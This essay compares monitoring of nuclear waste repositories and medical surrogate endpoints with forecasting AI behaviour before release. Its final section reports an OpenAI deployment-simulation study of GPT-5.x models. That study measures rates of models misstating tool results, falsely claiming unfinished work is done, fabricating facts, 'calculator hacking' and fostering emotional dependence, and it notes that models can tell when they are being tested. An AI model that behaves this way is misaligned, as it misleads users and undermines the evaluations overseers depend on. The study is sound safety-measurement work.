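| Manufacturing defects | A bad weld or casting | Before burial | A flaw in the metal | Yes, by inspection before burial |
| Overheating | Canisters too close together, or dry clay | Canister hottest after about 20 years | Higher temperatures than predicted | Yes |
| Uneven wetting of the clay | Rock that supplies too little water in places | Full wetting takes 10 to over 40,000 years | Low swelling pressure, extra heat | Partly |
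| Rock damage | Heat stresses the rock before the clay can support it | Mostly 50 to 1,000 years | Rising stress, then cracks | Partly |
| Slow corrosion | Sulphide reaches the copper | Over 100,000 years, if SKB is right | A slightly thinner wall | Hardly |
| Erosion of the clay | Very dilute meltwater from an ice sheet | Probably after 100,000 years | Fresher groundwater, then missing clay | No |
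| Earthquake | Magnitude 5 or more nearby | Any time | No dependable warning | No |
| Human intrusion | Someone drills into the repository | Once people forget it is there | Lost records and markers | No |

### Failures with early signs

Staff will weld each canister shut after loading the fuel, according to SKB's *The barriers in the KBS-3 repository in Forsmark* (2016). A bad weld is there from the start, so inspectors can look for it before the canister goes underground. But a test that is reliable enough for one canister may not be reliable enough for 6,000. If one weld in 1,000 had a serious flaw and inspectors caught 90% of those, the chance of burying at least one flawed canister would still be 45%.

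Overheating also shows early. The Swedish and Finnish programmes want to keep the clay below 100°C so that it remains chemically stable. In Rutqvist and Tsang's simulations, the canister surface peaks after about 20 years, at 72°C at Forsmark and 76°C at Olkiluoto, the Finnish site, if water flows easily through the rock. If the rock is nearly watertight, the peaks are 84°C and 94°C. Normal temperatures after 20 or 30 years would be strong evidence against overheating, because the canister would already be past its hottest period.

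Temperature also helps to show whether the clay is getting wet. The clay is fully wet and swollen within 10 years in permeable rock, but this takes more than 40,000 years in nearly watertight rock, which can't replace water as fast as the clay draws it in. Heat also drives moisture away from the canister, and dry clay conducts heat poorly, so the canister gets 12 to 18 degrees hotter in the simulations with tight rock. An unexpectedly hot canister could therefore be a sign of dry clay decades or millennia before anyone could see the final result. Engineers would first have to rule out other causes, such as rock that conducts heat less well than they thought.

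Slow wetting leaves the wall of the deposition hole without support, though it does not release anything by itself. The heated rock expands and squeezes the hole. In the simulations, the stress on the wall peaks after about 50 years, at 145 megapascals at Forsmark and 109 at Olkiluoto. Wet clay swells and presses against the wall with about 8 megapascals, which greatly increases the load the rock can bear. If the clay is still dry when the stress peaks, the stress exceeds the strength of the rock at both sites, and the resulting cracks could let water flow more easily along the hole.

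Researchers have already seen rock flake from the walls of holes at Äspö, and SKB's safety assessment assumes that a damaged zone will form along the deposition holes at Forsmark. Finding such cracks at Forsmark would confirm that assumption and would not necessarily indicate a problem. Damage much deeper or more widespread than SKB assumes would be a warning sign.

When SKB seals the Swedish repository, many canisters will have passed their peak temperature, but few of the holes that hold them will have reached maximum stress. The Finnish repository will stay open longer, so the rock around its oldest canisters should reach maximum stress while people are still working underground.

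A programme could keep its repository open longer to observe more. But the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) wrote in an earlier edition of its survey, *Consideration of Timescales in Post-closure Safety of Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2006), that harmful changes may occur while the repository is open, especially in water-saturated rock, and may get worse the longer it stays open. Future societies might also fail to maintain and guard it.

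### Damage too slow to detect

Some processes begin within the monitoring window but change the readings too little to detect. Whether a change is detectable depends on the measurement error. Suppose that after 50 years, the readings from a faulty and a sound repository should differ by D, and that measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of E. If the reading is exactly what a sound repository should give, its likelihood ratio is

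e^(−D²/2E²)

| Size of D | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of E | 0.995 | 9.96% |
| Equal to E | 0.61 | 6.3% |
| Three times E | 0.011 | 0.1% |

If copper corroded at 0.6 micrometres a year instead of 0.5, a canister wall would last about 83,000 years instead of 100,000. After 50 years, the two losses would differ by only 5 micrometres. The test parcels at Äspö differed from one another by nearly as much, so such measurements could hardly distinguish the two rates. A much higher rate would be easy to detect on coupons, but only once sulphide had reached the copper. Until then, a canister with a dangerous supply of sulphide on the way would look the same as any other.

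Whether monitoring can detect a process can depend on the indicator. In Rutqvist and Tsang's simulations with tight rock, the clay around the canister draws water from the clay mixture in the tunnel above. The share of the mixture's pore space filled with water falls from 59% to 48% over about 2,000 years. This averages less than 0.3 percentage points in 50 years, which would be very hard to measure. The temperature difference of at least 12 degrees is far easier to detect. If temperature measurements and predictions had a combined error of 4 degrees, the difference would be three times the error, and a normal temperature would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.01.

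### Failures that need new conditions

The clay will erode only if the groundwater changes. Strömberg and Dverstorp, who worked at SSM, write that SKB expects very dilute water to reach some of the holes with the highest flow in connection with a future ice age. In such water, tiny clay particles stay suspended and drift away through fractures in the rock, until groundwater flows directly over the copper shell. If the water also contains a lot of sulphide, it may eventually corrode through the shell.

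Liakka and Näslund (2025) estimate in *Climate and climate-related issues for Forsmark* that, without human carbon dioxide emissions, ice would next cover the site in about 95,000 to 100,000 years. With emissions, it arrived more than 100,000 years from now in every simulation, though they still expect ice within the next million years. In the last ice age, ice took about 50,000 years to reach Forsmark after it first formed in the Scandinavian mountains. Future ice growth in those mountains could therefore give people a very long warning, but today's instruments have nothing to record.

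In SKB's scenario, an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more moves a large fault zone near the repository. The movement spreads to smaller fractures, and a fracture that crosses a deposition hole may shear the canister. Such an earthquake could happen in any year, but decades without one are weak evidence about the risk. If strong earthquakes occurred once in 10,000 years at a dangerous site and once in 100,000 years at a safe one, the chance of 50 years without one would be 99.5% at the dangerous site and 99.95% at the safe site. Someone who initially put the probability that the site was dangerous at 10% would lower it only to 9.96% after those 50 years.

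Measurements of the clay or the canister cannot predict human intrusion, such as drilling, because it depends on what people in the future know and want. NEA found that programmes generally do not count on monitoring, restrictions or records to prevent intrusion for more than a few hundred years, although records and markers may last much longer.

For these failures, a programme has to rely on limits to what could plausibly happen, which NEA's *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013) asks it to set "with reasonable confidence". Early measurements can still show where the repository is vulnerable. Even without knowing when an earthquake will happen, geologists can map the fractures it might move and avoid them.

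### Why an important parameter can be a poor indicator

Modellers often vary the parameters in a safety assessment to see which ones change the calculated dose most. The parameters that rank highest may still be poor ones to monitor, because the ranking reflects effects over the whole claim horizon, while monitoring can use only differences that appear within the monitoring window. A good indicator has to matter for safety and also differ measurably between a sound and a faulty repository within that window.

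SKB's argument that only a few holes will lose their clay depends on the groundwater staying salty enough in all but a few of them. Hydrologists can measure the salt content accurately today, and SKB's predictions start from those measurements. But two sites with the same readings now may have very different groundwater after an ice age, and hydrologists could not distinguish them by repeating the measurements for 50 years.

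SKB assumed that the sulphide concentrations measured at Forsmark would stay the same into the distant future. SSM asked for more information about whether microbes could produce additional sulphide, and whether this would happen throughout the rock or directly on exposed copper, which would be worse. Samples taken today cannot show how active microbes will be next to a canister that has lost its clay, although they can reduce uncertainty about the present concentration.

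Groundwater flow may change much sooner. Under the two highest emission scenarios that Liakka and Näslund consider, the sea covers Forsmark for at least 5,000 or 10,000 years. The flow through the rock would then be much weaker, and people could not easily reach the site. Decades of flow measurements would not describe that period, although they might be more relevant again once the land re-emerged.

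By contrast, researchers can already measure in the laboratory how fast clay erodes in dilute water. But Strömberg and Dverstorp say this rate has a smaller influence on SKB's calculated risk, because only a small fraction of the holes would erode at all. More precise erosion experiments might therefore change the result less than better evidence about how many holes are exposed.

Water flow into each deposition hole comes closest to meeting both requirements. Workers can measure it before they put a canister in, and later erosion would do the most damage in holes with high flow. If 60 of 6,000 holes were dangerous, and a test rejected 80% of those along with 5% of the good ones, SKB would lose 345 holes and only 12 dangerous ones would remain. Strömberg and Dverstorp thought that choosing holes carefully could be an efficient way to reduce the risk, and that thicker copper would help much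 less. In 2014, SKB still had to work out how to apply such a rule in practice.

### When the indicator improves and the outcome gets worse

Doctors often cannot wait years to see whether a drug prevents deaths, so they measure something that changes sooner, called a surrogate endpoint. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as an example that works. Lowering blood pressure has no immediate benefit, but trials have shown that it reduces the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Trials of new blood pressure drugs therefore have to show only that the drugs lower blood pressure.

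Extra heartbeats seemed an equally good surrogate. People who have many of them after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that a drug could suppress their extra beats. Based on the surrogate, the drugs were therefore expected to help.

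NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo. Deaths from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so they did not help as warning signs either.

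*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains one way this can happen. A drug may affect survival directly as well as through the surrogate, and a harmful direct effect can outweigh the benefit.

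The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a strict requirement for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once the whole history of the surrogate up to some time is known, knowing which treatment the patient received should not change the expected death rate:

death rate given the surrogate's history and the treatment = death rate given the surrogate's history alone

If extra beats had met this requirement, the drugs could have affected survival only by reducing extra beats, and we would expect fewer deaths among patients who took them. A surrogate that predicts death very well in untreated patients can still fail in treated ones, because the treatment may change the connection between the surrogate and death.

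*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists other cases like CAST, including fluoride treatment for osteoporosis, which made bones denser but increased fractures. With cancer drugs, the uncertainty can last for years after approval. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites an earlier review of American cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012, two-thirds of which relied on surrogates. About four and a half years later, 86% of the drugs approved on surrogates had either failed to show that they prolonged life or had unknown effects on survival. Some may still have worked, but the surrogate results had not established whether they did.

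Doctors trust blood pressure as an indicator because they have compared it with the outcome many times. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* quotes a trial report that relied on a pooled analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in risk. Repository engineers have no such record, so they rely on physical reasoning about why an indicator should matter. That reasoning is often better founded than what doctors knew about extra heartbeats, but it may still miss a second effect.

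Rutqvist and Tsang's simulations contain a possible example. If engineers chose a clay that wets and swells sooner, their readings of swelling pressure would improve. The clay would also support the walls of the deposition holes better, and Rutqvist and Tsang recommend it. But in the simulations with quick wetting, the swollen clay in the tunnel above also helps to pull the tunnel's side walls apart, with a tension of up to about 10 megapascals, enough to crack the rock. A programme that judged the new clay only by its swelling pressure would miss this damage.

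An early indicator is most likely to mislead when people change a system to improve the indicator. Swelling pressure keeps its usual connection with the condition of the rock if engineers only monitor it, but once they choose a clay for its high readings, they need separate evidence that the rock is safer too. Similarly, an AI developer who trains a model until a warning sign disappears needs separate evidence that the model is safer.

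## How repository programmes choose measurements and read the results

Engineers can afford to monitor only a small part of what they could measure in a repository, and they cannot reach most of the instruments again once the clay is in place. They therefore have to decide in advance what to measure, which readings to expect and what to do if the readings differ. *Repository Performance Confirmation* (Hansen, 2011) reviews how two American programmes, Yucca Mountain and WIPP, made these decisions.

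Hansen, of Sandia, describes an eight-step procedure from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research body. Planners first choose the parameters and test methods, predict the readings, set tolerances for the key parameters, and decide when a test is complete and how far a result may deviate. Then they install the instruments. The last three steps are to collect data, analyse them and recommend corrective action if needed. Setting the tolerances in advance prevents the kind of adjustment that made the 1989 match in Room D weak evidence. The operator must carry out the plan once the regulator grants a licence.

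### Three hundred candidates at Yucca Mountain

The planners for Yucca Mountain began by asking specialists what to measure and how, and received more than 300 combinations of a parameter and a method. The specialists considered how sensitive the repository's calculated performance was to each parameter, how confident they were in the value already in the models, and how accurately the method could measure it. Considering confidence lowered the priority of important parameters whose values were already well known.

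Managers weighted the criteria to give each candidate activity a score. They then compared possible sets of activities, merged related ones and deleted those that did little to support the safety assessment or compliance with the rules. Twenty activities remained, including mapping fractures, testing corrosion and recording rainfall at six weather stations.

Hansen concedes that the selection was subjective in many respects and perhaps less transparent than it should have been. The main activities also dated from 2004, four years before the safety assessment in the licence application. Hansen wanted the next version of the plan to start from that assessment. Analysts would use its results to find the uncertain parameter that explains most of the variation in calculated dose, then the one that explains most of what is left, and so on until no other parameter makes a noticeable difference.

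One key parameter in the 2008 assessment was the threshold at which stress corrosion cracks start to form in waste packages after earthquake shaking. Long-term corrosion tests would therefore have had fairly high priority, although they had no approved test plan yet. The Department of Energy moved to withdraw the application before anyone could revise the list, and licensing work stopped on 30 September 2011.

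Hansen's method is more transparent, but it relies on the model that the measurements are supposed to check. A process that the modellers left out has no parameter to rank, so a programme that chose every measurement this way would never look for it. The specialists at Yucca Mountain could at least suggest things that were not in the model. Ranking parameters by dose also does not account for how soon they will change.

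### Ten parameters at WIPP

In its 1996 application for WIPP, the Department of Energy screened monitoring parameters with five criteria. A parameter had to be significant for the disposal system, address an important concern, give meaningful data in a short time, be measurable without damaging the repository, and complement the monitoring already required by hazardous-waste law. The third criterion comes close to requiring a diagnostic indicator. None of the criteria required a link to the calculated releases, and staff worked out those links later.

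| Parameter | Link to safety, according to Hansen |
|---|---|
| Creep closure and stresses | Faster closure may mean that rock is coming loose |
| Extent of deformation | Fractures that join up affect how staff close off the rooms |
| Start of brittle deformation | None |
| Displacement of deformed features | Shows how the rock moves as a whole |
| Groundwater composition | Tests models of flow and chemistry |
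| Changes in groundwater flow | Tests models of the groundwater basin |
| Drilling rate in the area | Changes the calculated releases from future drilling |
| Chance of drilling into a brine reservoir | No significant effect |
| Sinking of the ground surface | Little effect |
| Radioactivity of the waste | Matters if someone drills into it |

Three of the ten therefore have little or no effect on calculated safety. In 2001 a National Research Council panel recommended monitoring selected performance indicators during the 35 to 100 years before closure, which would reduce some uncertainties in the safety assessment. WIPP did not change its list. In a conference paper also called *Repository Performance Confirmation*, Hansen (2012) remarked that people do not readily accept changes to confirmation practices.

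Hansen still considers the WIPP programme effective, both technically and in reassuring the public. A fixed list produces a long record that is comparable from year to year, and it stops an operator from dropping a parameter once the readings become awkward. But WIPP could have kept these advantages while adding new parameters to the original ten.

### The European projects

Since 2009 the European Union has funded three successive projects on repository monitoring: MoDeRn, Modern2020 and MODATS. MoDeRn's *Final Report Summary*, published on CORDIS, the EU's website for research results, describes the procedure that the project's eighteen partners developed. A programme starts with its main objectives, then identifies the processes that matter and draws up a preliminary list of parameters. Engineers check whether the available technology can measure these parameters accurately enough and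 whether any measurements overlap. Finally, they carry out the monitoring and use the results in decisions. They expect to repeat this cycle several times as the safety case changes.

One MoDeRn case study started from safety functions, such as limiting the release of radioactive substances and delaying their movement. It identified the repository components that contribute to each function, then the features worth monitoring. This partly avoids the weakness of ranking by dose, because engineers can consider how a barrier might fail even if the model does not include that failure. Modern2020 later worked on methods for cutting the preliminary list to a final one, according to CORDIS.

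People who live near a site may want different measurements from those a programme would choose. Bergmans, Meyermans and colleagues (2019), in *Repository Monitoring in the Context of Repository Governance*, involved residents from Belgium, Finland, France and Sweden in the Modern2020 project. Earlier workshops had shown that local people expect monitoring to provide continuous information on the repository's performance. Radiation detectors would run continuously but reveal almost nothing about that performance. According to SKI, participants in the 2004 Swedish workshop accepted that a programme might run some tests only to answer public concerns. They thought the programme should then say openly that it did not expect to learn anything about safety from them.

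MODATS, which ran from 2021 to 2024, dealt more with handling the data. *Advancements in Monitoring Data Management, Modelling and Visualisation* (White and Verstricht, 2024) lists work on collecting and processing measurements and on digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep updating with new readings. In a September 2025 talk about the project, the Finnish research centre VTT (2025) pointed out that tools change quickly, from flat maps to digital twins and machine learning, while repositories are still early in their lives. Investigations for the Finnish site began in the 1980s, so engineers may have to compare readings with older records in a very different form.

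### How long the sensors lasted

The Prototype Repository, SKB's full-scale trial at Äspö, shows how many sensors can keep working next to warm, wet clay. It had an inner section with four heated canisters and an outer one with two. *Prototype Repository* (Goudarzi, 2023) covers the inner section from September 2001 until January 2023, when SKB began to take it apart. By then 299 of the section's 363 sensors were out of order, excluding those that measured water pressure in the rock. The 64 still working were 18% of the total, equivalent to losing about 8% of the working sensors each year. All the heaters in three of the four canisters had also failed.

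SKB dismantled the outer section in 2011, after about seven and a half years of measurements. Nilsson (2014), in another report called *Prototype Repository*, counted the sensors that were still working. The table leaves out the thermocouples, which measured temperature.

| Type of sensor | Installed | Working at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, with a vibrating wire | 67 | 49 (73%) |
| Pressure, with an electrical bridge circuit | 49 | 12 (24%) |
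| Humidity and suction | 147 | 45 (31%) |

Water destroyed many of the sensors by leaking in through joints and cable tubes. More failed after November 2004, when staff closed the tunnel's drains and the water pressure rose. In the inner section, 51 of 74 humidity sensors failed when the clay around them became saturated. A sensor that fails this way can show when the water arrived but not what happens afterwards, and the clay will be saturated for most of the repository's life.

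FEBEX, an experiment with heaters and clay at the Grimsel Test Site in Switzerland, had 632 sensors and started heating in 1997. Researchers finished dismantling it in 2015. *FEBEX-DP Post-mortem analysis* (Rey, Sanz and García-Siñeriz, 2016) reports squashed cables, corrosion, an instrument box full of water and a cable that the swelling clay had stretched.

A sensor that still works can also give wrong readings. If its readings slowly drift, the drift may look like a slow change in the clay, and nobody can take the sensor out to recalibrate it. Drift was small in the sensors Nilsson tested. All 17 retrieved water-pressure sensors read within about 2% of the pressure applied in the laboratory. But these sensors still worked, so they may have been in better condition than the ones that had failed.

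Nilsson found a much larger error in the sensors for total pressure in the clay. The manufacturer had supplied two equations for converting the signal into a pressure, a straight line and a curve. SKB had used the straight line, which gave readings more than 30% too high at pressures below about 5 megapascals. One sensor's reading was 4.1 megapascals when the true pressure was 3. The curve was accurate to about 1%. The error had gone unnoticed for years, and Nilsson discovered it only because SKB had dug up some of the sensors. Nilsson advised connecting every type of sensor to the recording system before installation and testing it with a known load.

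### Cables, batteries and wireless signals

An ordinary sensor needs a cable, and a cable through the clay could let water past the barrier. In the outer section of the Prototype Repository, the optical fibres that measured canister temperature stopped working after about three years. Water had travelled along them to the box that recorded the readings. European regulators and waste agencies agree that monitoring must not compromise the barriers, but they have drawn different conclusions from that principle.

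As of 2004, SKB planned little or no direct monitoring of the canisters and clay in the real repository and wanted no instruments in the clay, according to SKI. For the first phase of operation, it was considering measurements of temperature, small earthquakes, groundwater and the wetting of the tunnel backfill. Japan's programme was considering sensors inside the repository that would send data wirelessly through the rock, perhaps even after closure.

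MoDeRn's researchers later showed that wireless transmission is possible. Their high-frequency radio signals travelled more than 5 metres through saturated clay, far enough to reach a nearby tunnel, and they expected the batteries to last 20 to 25 years. Low-frequency magnetic signals crossed 225 metres of rock, using antennas about 7 metres across. The researchers estimated that sending 1,000 readings a week for a century would take as much energy as two mobile phone batteries hold. The battery would still have to hold its charge for a century, and the sensor would have to survive that long. Wireless transmission avoids the long cable, but sensors can still flood or drift.

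Instruments in the surrounding rock could also follow the wetting without touching the barrier, because seismic waves travel differently through wet and dry clay. MoDeRn found that a common simplification in the calculations was too crude for this and developed better methods. A programme can instead set up a pilot section with many instruments and dismantle it before closure. Swedish caution about the clay seems reasonable if SKB can learn enough from such experiments, but it means SKB will have no direct readings from the clay around the real canisters.

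### What to compare a reading with

David Bennett and Matthew White told the Swedish workshop that programmes should judge readings against a realistic forecast of how the repository will evolve. The predictions in a safety assessment are often a poor standard because modellers tend to make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, which can lead them to predict larger responses than will occur.

Suppose a safety assessment for Olkiluoto cautiously assumes a peak temperature of 94°C everywhere, which is the simulated peak for nearly watertight rock. The simulated peak for permeable rock is 76°C, so if workers have found plenty of water in one deposition hole, engineers should expect a reading of 76°C there, even though it is 18 degrees below the assessment's figure. A reading of 88°C in the same hole would look safe compared with 94°C, but it would be 12 degrees too high for a wet hole and might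 mean that the clay is staying dry.

Hansen describes two kinds of threshold for Yucca Mountain. The expected range covers the values used in the safety assessment, with some allowance for natural variation and measurement error. Condition limits lie outside this range, and Hansen thinks they would usually fall well short of the point where a barrier stops working or the repository no longer complies with regulations. If readings stay in the expected range, the safety assessment's calculated result remains acceptable. But a range based on pessimistic assumptions could include the 88°C reading, so nobody would have to investigate it. Engineers therefore also need a narrower range, based on the realistic forecast, to test whether they understand the repository.

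### False alarms among hundreds of sensors

Narrow ranges produce false alarms, especially when there are many sensors. Suppose that a sound repository has 363 sensors, as many as the inner section at Äspö, and staff compare each with its forecast once a year. The errors follow a bell curve and are independent of one another. If the range includes 99% of normal readings, about 3.6 sensors a year will fall outside it by chance. The probability of at least one false alarm in a year is

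1 − 0.99^363 = 97%

To reduce this to 5%, staff would have to widen the range until only about one in 7,100 normal readings fell outside it. They would then miss more real faults. The assumed fault in the table shifts the readings of three neighbouring sensors by three standard deviations.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of noticing the fault that year |
|---|---|---|
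| One sensor outside the 99% range | 97% | 96% |
| One sensor outside the wider range | 5% | 51% |
| Two of three neighbours outside the 99% range | 3.5% | 74% |

Requiring two neighbouring sensors to agree works better than widening the range, because chance errors rarely affect both at once. But this rule requires independent errors and enough working sensors. The wrong equation at Äspö would have shifted all three pressure readings in the same direction, so their agreement would not have revealed the error. If only 64 of the 363 sensors still worked, scattered at random, only about 10 of the 121 groups of three would have at least two working sensors.

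### Who decides what a deviation means

When a reading is outside its expected range, the operator first investigates whether the fault is in the sensor, the model or the repository itself. Sensors fail so often that engineers will usually be right to suspect the sensor first, but this habit could also lead them to dismiss a real warning.

At Äspö the pressure in the clay and backfill changed abruptly several times. Goudarzi traced the changes to the closing of the drains in 2004, a broken borehole seal in 2006 and work on a new tunnel nearby from 2007. An increase in late 2014 probably came from the replacement of leaking seals. These explanations are convincing because staff knew from other records when each event happened. Engineers will find it harder to check such explanations in a backfilled repository, where they have fewer records and no access to the instruments.

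The clay at Äspö did not wet as forecast, which led to a dispute about what the deviation meant for safety. Some deposition holes became much wetter within a few years while others remained essentially dry, and the differences were hard to predict. Before installation, water had flowed into the wettest hole of the inner section more than 100 times as fast as into the driest. SKB accepted that wetting times varied but argued that whether wetting took a few years or a few thousand made no significant difference to safety. Workshop participants worried that dry clay might undergo mineral changes near the canister or let microbes survive. SKI said it would expect a detailed justification if SKB assumed that wetting could take any length of time. The readings counted against the wetting forecast, but whether they also weakened the safety claim depended on an argument that SKB had to make and the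 regulator had to judge.

WIPP has a more formal arrangement. The Department of Energy runs the monitoring, investigates any reading beyond a trigger value and reports every year. WIPP must also meet the Environmental Protection Agency's recertification requirements every five years. In Sweden, the workshop participants wanted the regulator to help judge whether the confirmation work was sufficient, but thought very strict criteria might be unwise. SKB had no monitoring criteria that would trigger retrieving canisters. The only reason it could foresee for retrieving them was a later decision to reject the whole disposal method.

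Some flexibility is sensible, since nobody can list every possible deviation in advance. But without any agreed trigger, the company that has already buried the canisters is the first to judge an unexpected reading, and it can nearly always plausibly blame a broken sensor. SKB could at least agree with the regulator on a few readings that would halt further disposal until someone had explained them.

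Participants at an earlier workshop had suggested a check that would not depend on sensors. SKB would put canisters with real fuel in a demonstration tunnel and dig them up before it sealed the repository. In 2004 SKB agreed that the idea was worth considering but had not yet identified a clear purpose for such a test. Nilsson did not discover that the pressure equation was wrong until after SKB had dug up the sensors, which is a good argument for doing the test.

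## Forecasting an AI model's behaviour in use from tests before release

An AI developer can forecast how a new model will behave, release it, and count the cases of misbehaviour within weeks. No repository programme will be able to do this for its main safety claim. The developer also has less to infer, because people use the same model that it tested. But they may ask for things the testers never tried, give the model new tools, and use it far more often than the testers did.

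Ordinary safety tests are a poor basis for forecasting how a model will behave in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. The tests may miss many uses of the model, testers often pick prompts because they expect trouble, and models can often tell that they are being tested. The hard prompts that OpenAI uses at each release illustrate the second problem. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the prompts on harassment and 6.7% of those on sexual content, but in real conversations disallowed sexual content was more common than harassment, with 110 cases per 100,000 replies compared with 63.

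### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed deployment simulation to forecast these rates directly. They start from people's conversations with the current model. They pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. For example, if someone sent GPT-5.2 four messages, GPT-5.4 might be given all four and GPT-5.2's first three replies, then write the fourth reply.

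An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any important finds to their list and fix the grading instructions for each item. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

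The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation does not show how users would respond to that reply. In early experiments, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or harmful treatment of vulnerable users, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty.

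The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, so GPT-5.4 was the main test. They registered a first forecast before its release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second in April 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table shows some of these second forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
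|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The most impressive forecast was for tool results, where the rate tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as predicted. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have given an error of about a factor of three.

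### Directions and rates

A developer may mainly want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the hard prompts, which cover nine kinds of forbidden content. In 13 cases, the rate in use changed at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

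With so few cases, each one counts for nearly eight percentage points. Three of the hard prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremist content. None of the models had failed any of the prompts on that topic, so their scores were tied and predicted no change. The simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. The ties are still a weakness, since extremist content in use increased more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 while the test score stayed perfect.

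The researchers also compared the forecast rates with the real ones for all 20 behaviours and three releases, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always much more common than others, and any method that gets these large differences roughly right will have a high correlation. GPT-5.4, for example, produced extremist content about five times per 100,000 replies and fabricated facts more than 300 times. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87, and the median error is about 1.5-fold with either method.

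### Why "no change" was hard to beat

Before the release, Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this no-change forecast. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real count:

penalty = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies the graders checked, and K is the number they flagged. A lower penalty is better. The table gives the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation had no advantage over the other method.

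| Version of the forecast | Against no change | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered in April, results unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After later corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

No version of the simulation beat the no-change forecast at the usual 0.05 significance level, and the pre-release version did not clearly beat the hard prompts either. The researchers made both corrections after seeing the results, and each made the simulation look worse. One fixed a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 268, which had made the no-change forecast seem much less accurate than it was.

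The overall result depends on three behaviours. The simulation did much worse than a forecast of no change on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on tool results. The differences on the other 17 behaviours nearly cancelled out.

The no-change forecast did well partly because GPT-5.4 was so similar to GPT-5.2. Nine of the 20 rates changed less than 1.5-fold, and the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for only three of those, but it was closer for eight of the 11 that changed more. Williams and colleagues reasonably emphasise the larger changes, because developers most need warning of those. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and selecting the ones that did also removes the cases in which the no-change forecast was bound to do well.

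A developer has to start from the forecasts instead. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Four of those changes happened, one was much smaller than forecast, and in the other three the rate moved in the opposite direction. Some of these false alarms came from a constant bias in the simulation. For harassment, it gave 38 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2, when the real rate was 56. The researchers therefore predict the direction of a change by comparing simulations of the old and new models, which largely cancels this kind of bias.

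The forecast for tool results is the strongest evidence for the simulation, because the no-change forecast was far off. But few changes were that large, so the study provides little evidence of how well the method would predict a release that behaved very differently from the last one.

### Errors from the simulated environment

To find out why the forecasts were wrong, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' requests were the same as in real use, so differences from the real rates had to come mainly from the simulated environment. Comparing this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations showed the effect of using older conversations.

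The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. They also found that the two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled, as errors did in the simulations of Room D, so improving the environment could make some forecasts worse at first.

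This is encouraging because fixing software is easier than predicting what people will ask. But a developer can run this check on a new model only after people have used that model. Before release, she can check the environment only with the old model, which may use the tools differently.

Real rates also change while a model is in use, and for the typical behaviour they varied more within the life of one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes changes the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and people's requests change too. The comparison for GPT-5.4 covered only the second and third weeks after its release, so even a perfect match would not have shown that the forecast would hold six months later.

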